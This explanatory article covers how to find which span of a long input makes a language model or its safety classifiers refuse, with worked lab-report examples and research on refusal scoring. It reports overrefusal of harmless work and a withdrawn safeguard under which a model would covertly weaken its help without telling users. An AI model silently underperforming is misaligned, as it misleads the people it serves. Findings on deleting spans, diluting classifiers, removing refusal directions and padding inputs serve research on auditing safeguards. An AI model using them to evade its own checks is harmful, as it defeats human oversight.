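# Finding Which Part of a Long Input Makes a Language Model Refuse

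## What does it mean for a span to trigger a refusal?

A refusal is a response in which a language model, or a classifier around it, declines a request. When the request is a single question, the person who typed it can usually guess the reason. This is harder when the input is a whole contract, code repository or medical file, because the system normally declines all of it even if only one sentence caused the refusal. Localization is the task of finding that sentence. Users need it to fix mistaken refusals, and developers need it to check what their safety systems react to.

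Suppose the quality manager of a hospital laboratory pastes the lab's yearly report into a chat and asks for a one-page summary. The report has sixteen passages on subjects such as staffing, equipment, test accuracy and waste disposal, and nothing in it is dangerous. The system refuses anyway, with a notice that gives biology as the reason but doesn't identify a passage. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request overrefusal. The report presumably contains a trigger, which is a span or set of spans whose presence turns an answer into a refusal. A span is any continuous stretch of the input, from one word to several paragraphs.

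### Where a refusal can arise

The refusal can come from a classifier that reads the input, from the language model itself, or from a classifier that reads the output as the model writes it.

A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that judges whether an input or output is unsafe. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a new set of these classifiers, which detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If a classifier flags the input, the caller receives a refusal and no text.

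Developers also train the model to turn down dangerous requests, a defence that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists separately from the classifiers. The model writes a sentence or two explaining that it will not help, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, classes this as a standard text response. A program that calls the model therefore has to examine the text to detect the refusal.

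The remaining possibility is a classifier that runs during generation. Language models produce text piece by piece, so a classifier can stop a response halfway through a sentence. Fable 5 has classifiers both on requests and during the response, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

A passage in the input can contribute to a refusal even if the refusal arrives only after the model has begun its output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes "exchange classifiers", which evaluate a response together with the conversation that led to it. Earlier systems examined the output in isolation, which left a weakness that exchange classifiers closed. With an exchange classifier, a passage in the laboratory report can help trigger a refusal partway through the summary. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the system first uses a probe that takes little compute to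 read the main model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system refused 0.05% of production traffic. A span could affect the probe, the stronger classifier or both, and a caller can't tell which because they see only the final verdict.

### What a caller learns

Programs use a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a structured response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the response contains when a classifier declines a request. The server still returns the ordinary success code and reports the refusal in a few fields of the response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

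| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | The value "refusal", where a finished answer would have "end_turn" |
| `category` | The policy area, or nothing if the refusal fits no named area |
| `explanation` | A sentence for human readers, whose wording can change |
| `recommended_model` | In some cases, another model to try |
| `usage` | The number of tokens that went in and came out |

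The named policy areas are cybersecurity, biology, developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* confirms that refusals from Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, work the same way.

None of these fields identifies a span. When a second model takes over, the response includes an item named `trigger`, but it repeats the policy category and contains no text from the input. The category is nearly useless to the quality manager, since almost every passage of a hospital laboratory's report relates to biology. It would help more with a mixed document, such as a company's annual report with one chapter on vaccines.

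Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the history entirely, but the response does not identify that turn. It is easy to find in a two-turn conversation but harder in a long one, and the trigger may be in text that no person in the conversation wrote. The classifiers on the Fable models review everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's explanation for ordinary users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic's most specific advice on where to look is for the reasoning category, where it tells developers to check the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) and the tool descriptions.

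In Anthropic's own apps, another model usually answers when Fable declines a request. Biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5, with a notice and a label on the answer. On the API, developers have to turn this fallback on. The quality manager may well get the summary this way, but the fallback doesn't identify which part of the input triggered the refusal. If the manager switches back to Fable while the laboratory report is still in the conversation, the same classifier may fire again.

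### How refusals by Fable 5 became visible

People can search for a trigger only if they know that a safeguard acted, and for a short time in June 2026 some users of Fable 5 had no way of knowing. At launch, the model visibly handed over flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Another safeguard covered work on frontier language models, such as building infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. For these requests, Fable 5 would keep responding but give less effective help, through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations, and the user would see no sign of it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

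AI researchers and developers protested, and Anthropic gave way within about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology and a warning that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly, and the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a fuller statement in which Anthropic explained its original choice. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because outsiders can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. By its own account, making the safeguard visible meant more mistaken refusals. The change also made localization possible for these requests, because investigators have no clear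 outcome to test against when an answer is quietly weakened.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it said that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Biology was the extreme case. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It had since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It said that everyday uses such as interpreting laboratory results should now mostly pass, but that there "will inevitably remain false positives". The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones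 are mistakes, though by September 2026 Anthropic counted biology among the categories where it measured few false positives.

A span is therefore a trigger only for a particular system at a particular date. The quality manager's report might have drawn a refusal in June and an answer in late August with the same wording. Models released in the same year also differ. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions, while the later Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5.

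### Tokens, spans and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The context window is the most tokens a model can handle at once, which is one million for Fable 5.2. If each passage of the laboratory report is 250 tokens long, the whole report is 4,000 tokens and fills 0.4% of that window. A user could paste in more than two hundred such reports and ask one question about all of them.

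Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models, because different models can split the same text differently. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, and it produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text. The 4,000 tokens become about 5,200, and token number 1,100 falls in a different sentence. A finding such as "the trigger is in passage 5" still refers to the same text.

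The choice of unit also determines how hard the search is. A document of *n* units contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 continuous spans. The laboratory report has 136 spans if the unit is the passage and 8,002,000 if it is the token, not counting triggers made of two or more separate spans. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a trial costs about three cents on the laboratory report and almost $8 on an input that nearly fills the context window. Anthropic charges for refusals in the biology category even when the model has written nothing.

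### Necessary spans and sufficient spans

"Passage 5 caused the refusal" can mean that the model would not have refused without passage 5. It can also mean that the model would have refused if given only passage 5. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

A span is necessary if removing it, and leaving everything else in place, ends the refusal. A span is sufficient if the system refuses it when it stands alone. In both tests the user's instruction, here the request for a summary, stays the same. In symbols, let *N* be the set of all sixteen passages and *S* any selection from them. Let *f*(*S*) be 1 if the system refuses the instruction together with the passages in *S*, and 0 if it answers. The investigation starts from a refusal of the whole document, so *f*(*N*) = 1. Then:

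- passage *i* is necessary if *f*(*N* without *i*) = 0;
- passage *i* is sufficient if *f*(*i* alone) = 1.

The definitions must also require that the system answer the instruction when it is given without a passage. Otherwise the instruction itself may trigger the refusal, and every passage could pass the test for sufficiency without contributing to the refusal.

Both definitions also apply to sets of spans. Under the conditions above, the complete document is a necessary and sufficient set, but identifying it doesn't help locate the trigger. Small sets are more useful because they narrow down which text triggers the refusal.

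Context affects the two tests differently. The result of the necessity test depends on the other fifteen passages. If one of them would cause a refusal by itself, removing passage 5 won't prevent the refusal, however strongly the classifier reacts to passage 5. The sufficiency test can also mislead, because it takes the passage out of its surroundings. A list of bacteria may look suspicious alone but ordinary under the heading "Quality control, hospital laboratory", so a refusal of the list alone might have little to do with why the system refused the report.

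Both tests measure whether a passage affects the refusal, not whether it is objectionable. Suppose passage 9 of the laboratory report describes a technician accidentally pricking a finger on a contaminated needle. If the manager asks a colleague to find the problem, the colleague might well choose passage 9 because it is the most alarming part of the document. But if the manager deletes it and the system still refuses, passage 9 was not necessary for the refusal, and if the system summarizes the passage when given it alone, it was not sufficient either.

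Text that would trouble no human reader can also set off a classifier. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* reports that harmless material could trigger the filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Examples include git commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program), text in Base64 (a common way of encoding data), and long system prompts full of conditional rules. Anthropic explained that such material can resemble an attempt to disguise a request. Sonnet 4.5 is an old model, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement at the end of November 2026, and later classifiers may react to other things. But the example shows that picking out the worst passage in a document is not a reliable way to find the cause of a refusal, since the trigger may be a harmless feature that the classifier has learned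 to associate with harmful requests.

### One laboratory report in three versions

The sixteen-passage report can show how localization methods differ if the right answer is known in advance. In the three versions that follow, only passages 5 and 12 can affect whether the system refuses. The system is also simpler than a real one. It either refuses or answers, and the same input always gets the same result, whereas researchers studying real systems often work with a numerical refusal score.

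In the single-trigger case, passage 5 names the bacterial strains that the laboratory keeps to check its tests. The system refuses any selection of passages that includes passage 5 and answers every other selection.

In the either-trigger case, passage 12 lists the year's purchases and names the same strains. Each passage is enough by itself to trigger a refusal, so the system refuses any selection that includes passage 5, passage 12 or both.

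In the both-triggers case, neither the names nor passage 12, which is now a maintenance record for the laboratory's incubators, sets off the classifier alone. The system refuses only when the two passages appear in the same input, where together they resemble a description of growing bacteria.

There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to select from sixteen passages, including selecting none, and the rule in each case determines the outcome for every selection.

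| Case | The system refuses if the input has | Is passage 5 necessary? | Is passage 5 sufficient? | Refusals among the 65,536 selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trigger | passage 5 | Yes | Yes | 32,768 |
| Either-trigger | passage 5 or passage 12 | No | Yes | 49,152 |
| Both-triggers | passage 5 and passage 12 | Yes | No | 16,384 |

Passage 12 matches passage 5 on necessity and sufficiency in the either-trigger and both-triggers cases, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient in the single-trigger case. In the either-trigger case, no single passage is necessary, but passages 5 and 12 are necessary as a set because the refusal ends when both are removed.

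The quality manager sees the same notice in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. In the single-trigger case, the manager has to reword or leave out passage 5. In the either-trigger case, the manager has to reword or leave out both passage 5 and passage 12. In the both-triggers case, changing either one is enough.

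## How is a refusal measured?

Every method for finding a trigger needs a refusal score, which is the number it tries to explain. In the laboratory example, the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Researchers often use finer scores, which can show that a passage makes refusal more likely even if deleting it doesn't change whether the model refuses. However, the choice of score can change which passage a method identifies as the trigger.

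Suppose the model itself refuses the laboratory report in the single-trigger case, and begins its response with "I can't" with probability 0.80. Passage 3, on opening hours, uses the word "can't" several times. Without passage 3, the model still refuses but now usually begins with "I'm sorry", and the probability of "I can't" drops to 0.05. Without passage 5, the model writes the summary, and the probability drops to 0.01. Researchers normally measure these drops in natural logarithms, which gives 2.8 for passage 3 and 4.4 for passage 5. Passage 3 therefore looks almost two-thirds as important as passage 5, the real trigger, although it affects only the wording of the refusal.

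### Fixed openings

A language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability that a response begins with "I can't" is the probability of "I", times the probability of "can" after "I", times the probability of "'t" after "I can". Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum and avoids working with very small numbers. The resulting score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a response.

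In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to score refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A language model and human reviewers labeled Llama's full responses to 11,000 prompts. About 88% of the refusals used the phrase, but on a balanced sample the score separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of only 0.764.

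AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At 0.764, the score ranks almost one pair in four in the wrong order.

Coverage depends only on the refusals, while AUROC also depends on how the answered prompts score, so one can be high while the other is mediocre. The AUROC of 0.764 describes comparisons between unrelated prompts. Localization compares versions of the same document, which may be easier, so it won't necessarily fail one time in four.

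The type of apostrophe in a refusal phrase can also affect the measurement. Habibi and colleagues added up the probabilities of "I can't" with a straight and with a curly apostrophe, which the model treats as different tokens. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) searched finished responses for refusal phrases and found that a pattern with only the straight apostrophe missed 20 of 91 refusals in one dataset.

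*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures refusal as the total probability of a list of openings, such as "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". A longer list covers more wordings, though the sum counts some probability twice if one opening is the beginning of another. Lists also go out of date as the wording of refusals changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 4% or less.

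### The margin at the first token

Two papers measure refusal using only the first token of the response. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of first tokens such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I", because estimating a refusal rate from whole responses takes much longer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) converts a similar sum, *P*, into log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)). It presents this as an efficient substitute for generating and assessing the full response, which it describes as the most accurate test.

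A margin also takes account of how answers begin. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define it as

*G* = log [Σ exp(*zₜ*) over *t* in *R*] − log [Σ exp(*zₜ*) over *t* in *C*]

Here *zₜ* is the logit of token *t*, the raw number the model computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. *R* is a set of refusal openers, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As", and *C* is a set of compliance openers, including "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and "To". Each half of the formula is a log-sum-exp, which exponentiates the logits, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. The conversion to probabilities divides every term by the same total, which cancels, so *G* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' probabilities. If the refusal openers have a total probability of 0.60 and the compliance openers 0.15,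 *G* is log 4, or about 1.4. If deleting passage 5 changes the totals to 0.10 and 0.50, *G* becomes log 0.2, or about −1.6, and passage 5 scores 3.0.

The sign of *G* predicts whether the model will refuse. Foo and Lee tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, by comparing the sign with labels that other models gave to 180 full responses. The sign matched the labels for 81% of responses overall and for 97% of those where *G* was more than 3 away from zero. In a group of 60 responses with *G* near zero, it matched for 70%. The sign is therefore least reliable near the boundary between refusing and answering, where an investigator most needs to know whether a deletion has ended the refusal.

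A large change in the margin can also leave the outcome unchanged. Foo and Lee removed one component of the internal activations, the refusal direction, from four models, which lowered the margin by roughly 6 to 8 points. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49% and 10% in two others, and none in the fourth. The fourth model's average margin started at about 8.2 and fell by about 6.0, which would still favor refusal, although the two figures come from separate runs. Deleting a passage from the laboratory report could likewise reduce its refusal score sharply without getting the model to summarize the report.

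In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked single opening tokens on WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the multiple-choice options, collected eight or ten responses to each question and tallied how the responses began. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| Model | Opening token | Refusals that begin with it | Answers that begin with it | Share of responses with this opening that are refusals |
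|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 | about 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 | about 60% |

The tokens are less reliable than their almost perfect figures in the middle columns suggest. Qwen3-8B answered far more often than it refused, so even 0.8% of its answers came to more than 200 responses. The check is also somewhat circular, because Epifantsev and colleagues labelled a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot" or "I can't". A refusal phrased differently would have counted as an answer.

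The user's instruction also affects the score. Restoring the options and telling Llama-3.1-8B to reply with only a letter lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05 on questions that the model usually refused in open form. Scores are comparable only if the instruction stays the same in every test.

Developers can also build the measurement into the model. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin every response with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. The probability of the refusal marker then serves as the score. This requires retraining, and the text after the marker may not match it.

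### Partial refusals and reasoning

The first token of a response can't show whether the model answered only part of a request. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found partial compliance in 4% of the responses. Of the outright refusals, 10% were implicit, meaning the model never directly said it would not do the task. If the laboratory summary covered fifteen passages and skipped the bacterial strains without saying so, a first-token score would count it as an ordinary answer.

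A refusal score can also count an answer as a refusal. Kashif and colleagues found that 36 of 297 substantive responses in one dataset opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. A score that treats "As" as a refusal opener can misclassify such responses. The researchers recommend recording them as a third category.

Refusal is also harder to measure in models that reason before they answer, because their first tokens belong to the reasoning. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it is going to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and five responses from each piece. Outcomes varied less once the reasoning was fixed, which shows that the reasoning influenced the decision. In one small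 model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes, with average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome was settled more gradually. An investigator can measure the first token after the reasoning, but that score depends on what the model happened to write before it, so several samples of the reasoning are necessary.

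### Judges of the whole response

A judge is a language model that reads the finished response and labels it, for example as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. It can handle unusual wording and partial refusals, but each test requires generating the whole response and running a second model.

Judges agree fairly well with people. The judge that Li and colleagues used matched human labels on 95 of 100 responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a harder test, weighted towards the kinds of response that judges were most likely to get wrong. When its two judges agreed with each other, they matched a human on 81 of 89 responses. In seven of the eight errors, the judges labelled the response a refusal or partial refusal, while the human labelled it compliance. Such an error would hide a trigger, because a deletion that ended the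 refusal would seem to have had no effect.

A guard model is a poor substitute for a refusal judge because it assesses whether text is unsafe, and a polite refusal of a harmless request is safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 usually detected less overrefusal than simple phrase matching in the same fine-tuned models.

Some refusals are content-filtered API responses, which never reach the judge. These made up most refusals by Anthropic's models in one set of tests in *RefusalBench* (2026). A program should therefore check fields such as `stop_reason` before sending any text to a judge. The judge can also refuse to classify a response, as the one used by Li and colleagues did for 0.5% of responses.

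### Refusal rates and majority votes

Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. The refusal rate is the share of repeated responses to the same input that are refusals. It reflects real behaviour more closely than a first-token score, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten responses and 5 with a hundred.

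An investigator who needs only a yes or no can take a majority vote. Suppose that one test gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time and that the errors are independent. A majority of five is wrong if three, four or five tests are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the five tests can be wrong. The improvement matters because localization takes many tests. If an investigator deletes each of the sixteen passages in turn and tests once per deletion, all sixteen verdicts are right only 19% of the time. Testing each deletion five times and taking the majority raises this to 87%. That takes 80 tests, which cost about $2.40 at Fable 5.2's input price.

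Majority voting removes fewer errors in practice than it would if errors were independent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected twenty responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 876 harmful prompts, at various temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). One response matched the majority of all twenty 92.5% of the time, and a majority of five matched it 96.3% of the time. If each response had an independent 7.5% chance of error, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.4% of the time, not 3.7%. The errors were concentrated in borderline prompts, while 68% of prompts received the same label all twenty times. Voting helps little in borderline cases. If a model refuses an input 60% of the time, a majority of five will still be labeled an answer 32% of the time, so the refusal rate is more informative than the vote.

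### Why temperature zero is not enough

Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Larsen ran four models five times at this setting, and the label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. He suggests that the text probably varied because of small differences in how graphics chips round numbers. The judge was also inconsistent. In 9 of 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 had produced the same text five times, the judge gave that text different labels.

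A repeatable system can still be sensitive to wording. Suppose a model has a 0.51 probability of starting with a refusal and a 0.49 probability of starting with an answer. At temperature zero, it refuses every time. If deleting a table of staff numbers shifts 0.02 from refusing to answering, it answers every time. The table then passes the test for necessity, but so might almost any other passage, because any small change could have the same effect. Repeating the two tests would give the same results, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. To detect it, an investigator can make harmless edits elsewhere, such as rewording a heading, and see how often they also turn the refusal into an answer.

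### What each level of access allows

People who have a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can compute all of these scores, calculate gradients, and inspect internal activations. This includes developers with their own models and anyone working with an open model.

People who can see only token probabilities can still use fixed openings and first-token margins. But if a service returns only the few most probable tokens, it gives no value for an opener outside that list, and the margin becomes approximate.

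When a system returns only a verdict, the only way to learn more is to change the input and test again. The quality manager is in this position when a classifier blocks the laboratory report. The response contains no text for a judge to read, and the main model's probability of writing "I can't" would be irrelevant because the classifier made the decision. The classifier's developer can read its unsafe score directly, but the manager can only count refusals. Running the report through an open model would give the manager every score, but those scores would explain only the open model's behaviour.

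## How do triggers spread across a long input?

A real input can contain several triggers, or one made up of passages that are far apart. A search usually starts from the assumption that one passage caused the refusal, which is true in the single-trigger case of the laboratory report. In a conversation, earlier turns can affect whether the model refuses a later one. Some models also refuse more often just because the input is long, and then there may be no trigger to find. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on one kind of input, so it shows that these patterns exist but not how common they are.

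### Single phrases

A harmless phrase can become a trigger during safety training, when developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Suppose one request asks the model to explain the steps for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. Only the break-in and the theft are harmful, but the training links the refusal to the whole sentence, including "filing cabinet" and "explain the steps". The model may later refuse a harmless request that contains the same words.

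Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. The filing-cabinet request, for example, became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three increasing distances from the original. They trained two small models on the harmful requests, weighted at 20%, and ordinary harmless ones, weighted at 80%. The table gives the share of harmless versions that each model refused. The last column is calculated from the other two.

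| Model | Harmless version | Refused before training | Refused after training | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, "uncensored" | Closest to the training request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 68 |
| Llama 3, "uncensored" | Most distant | 2.0% | 45.4% | 43 |
| Llama 2 | Closest to the training request | 22.2% | 66.9% | 45 |
| Llama 2 | Most distant | 3.2% | 31.7% | 29 |

Training raised refusals most for the wording closest to the harmful requests, as the explanation predicts. But it also raised them a lot for the most distant wording, so the models had become more likely to refuse in general. One trained version of the Llama 3 model refused 96% of the school math problems in a standard test. Commercial models refuse harmless requests far less often, so the experiment shows how a trigger can form but not how often triggers form this way in practice.

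Light paraphrasing lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point in both models. The trigger was therefore not an exact string of words, so replacing a word or two might not remove it. Xue and colleagues also compared internal activations in Llama 2 and found that harmless questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than harmless questions it answered.

Related models can share triggers. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 models. It trained a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals, then scored which tokens influenced the classifier most. Models in the Qwen family and in the Gemma family often reacted to the same tokens, such as "sneak" and the word ending "ians". Llama models varied more. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high in several families.

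These scores describe the imitations, which all started from the same base model and learned from the same pool of prompts. The scoring also divides each token's influence by its frequency in English, which favours rare fragments such as "ians". This could account for some of the tokens shared by all families, but it doesn't easily explain why the families differ. So a phrase that triggers one Qwen model is a reasonable first guess for another, but it still needs testing on that model.

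### Several triggers in one document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. A harmless question can therefore reach the model alongside harmful passages that the user didn't choose. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, of which none, some or all were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

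Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. Some mixtures of harmful and harmless passages doubled the refusal rate, and increasing the total number of passages from three to seven in the same pattern added roughly 20–25% more refusals. Chemistry questions drew the most refusals. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages, though, and if every passage was harmful, the answer to a harmless question was probably missing. Some of these refusals may therefore have occurred because the model couldn't find the answer.

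A rising refusal rate also doesn't show whether each harmful passage is a trigger by itself or whether their effects add up. Suppose that each harmful passage has an independent 20% chance of being enough to cause a refusal. The chance that a document contains at least one such trigger is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% with three passages, and 1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79% with seven.

The rate rises even though no passage strengthens the effect of another. Under the same assumption, 21% of refused three-passage documents and 54% of refused seven-passage documents contain two or more triggers. As in the either-trigger case, deleting any one passage from these documents leaves the refusal in place. Longer documents are therefore more likely to contain redundant triggers, even if the model treats each passage separately.

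### Harmful text in a harmless task

A harmful passage does not always trigger a refusal. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful texts and asked them to do ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarizing the texts. On average, 51% of the translations and 40% of the summaries were harmful, compared with 7% of the responses when the task was to write new posts on the text's topic. Across all nine tasks, an average of 4% of Llama 3's responses were harmful, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro.

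These figures count responses that an OpenAI classifier flagged as harmful. The other responses include refusals but can also include harmless answers, particularly in tasks that make little use of the supplied text. The results still show that models often process a harmful passage without refusing.

The instruction can determine whether a passage acts as a trigger. In a smaller test on older models, Chu and colleagues asked the models to check the text for safety before translating it, and harmful responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 28%. The model could often detect the problem but didn't act on it unless asked. A similar sentence in a system prompt could make a model refuse a document it would otherwise summarize, and searching only the document would miss that sentence.

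The surrounding text also affects the response. Four of the six models in this smaller test generally gave fewer harmful responses as harmful text made up more of the input. They also gave fewer when the input contained several different harmful passages rather than repeated copies of one. With five passages, this difference was 30 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo. Moving a passage within the input also changed the results. Harmless text can similarly weaken a safety classifier's response to an unsafe passage, an effect called dilution.

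Deleting harmless passages from the laboratory report shortens it, but may also raise the proportion of words that the system treats as suspicious, which could make a refusal more likely.

### Meaning spread over distant passages

In the both-triggers case, neither passage causes a refusal without the other, so the system must combine information from different parts of the input. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether 15 models would avoid fulfilling harmful objectives that the input never stated in one place. Across input lengths, an average of 95–100% of responses were safe when the objective was explicit, compared with 40–60% when the models had to infer it.

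A response counted as safe unless a judge gave it the highest possible score for fulfilling the harmful objective. Incomplete and mistaken answers therefore counted as safe, so the true refusal rate may be lower than the safety rate. Length explained only part of the gap, since the average safety rate for inferred objectives was already 55% without any surrounding text and fell to 42% at 64,000 tokens.

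GPT-oss-20b worked out similarly scattered harmless objectives 95–100% of the time, so the models didn't fail simply because they couldn't connect the information. GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 12% of the longest inputs at a low reasoning setting and 63% at a high one. The same two passages could therefore trigger a refusal at one setting but not another, so an investigator has to keep the setting fixed.

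When a model refused, the cause may have been the combination of pieces or a single piece that looked suspicious on its own. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that individual pieces could contain hints of harmful intent. Giving the model each piece separately would help distinguish these explanations.

The main experiment used harmful objectives, so it doesn't measure how often models wrongly infer a harmful objective by combining innocent passages. A further test suggests that better protection can come with more mistaken refusals. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model gave safe responses to 82% and 55% of inferred objectives, up from 34% for the original. They also refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts that look unsafe, up from 1.6%. Those were single prompts, though, so the increase may be unrelated to combining distant passages.

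### Build-up over a conversation

A trigger that stays in a conversation can cause one refusal after another, which is why Anthropic tells developers to reset the context.

Build-up differs in that the earlier turns needn't contain anything that would cause a refusal alone. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared responses to identical requests with and without an earlier exchange. After answering one harmless question on the same topic, all nine models complied less often with the final request. An earlier refusal raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others. The study counted partial answers and requests for clarification as non-compliance, so not all of the change came from outright refusals.

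Longer conversations don't always bring more refusals. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that refusals increased over 20 turns. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that models carry out with simulated tools such as web search. Four models refused more often over several turns, and the other four refused more often in a single turn. The average difference was about 6 percentage points. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different prompts and tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

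A harmless earlier question can therefore be necessary for a refusal, although nobody reading the conversation for objectionable content would pick it out.

### Refusals that come with length

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding either before or after the task description in AgentHarm tasks. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles and textbooks related to the type of task, or descriptions of other tasks.

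With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's jumped as the input approached the model's maximum length.

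The comparisons of padding types and positions measured how well the models completed harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task. Since refusals and poor performance both lower the completion score, these results don't show which kind of padding caused more refusals. Some of the other task descriptions were also harmful, so that padding could have introduced triggers of its own.

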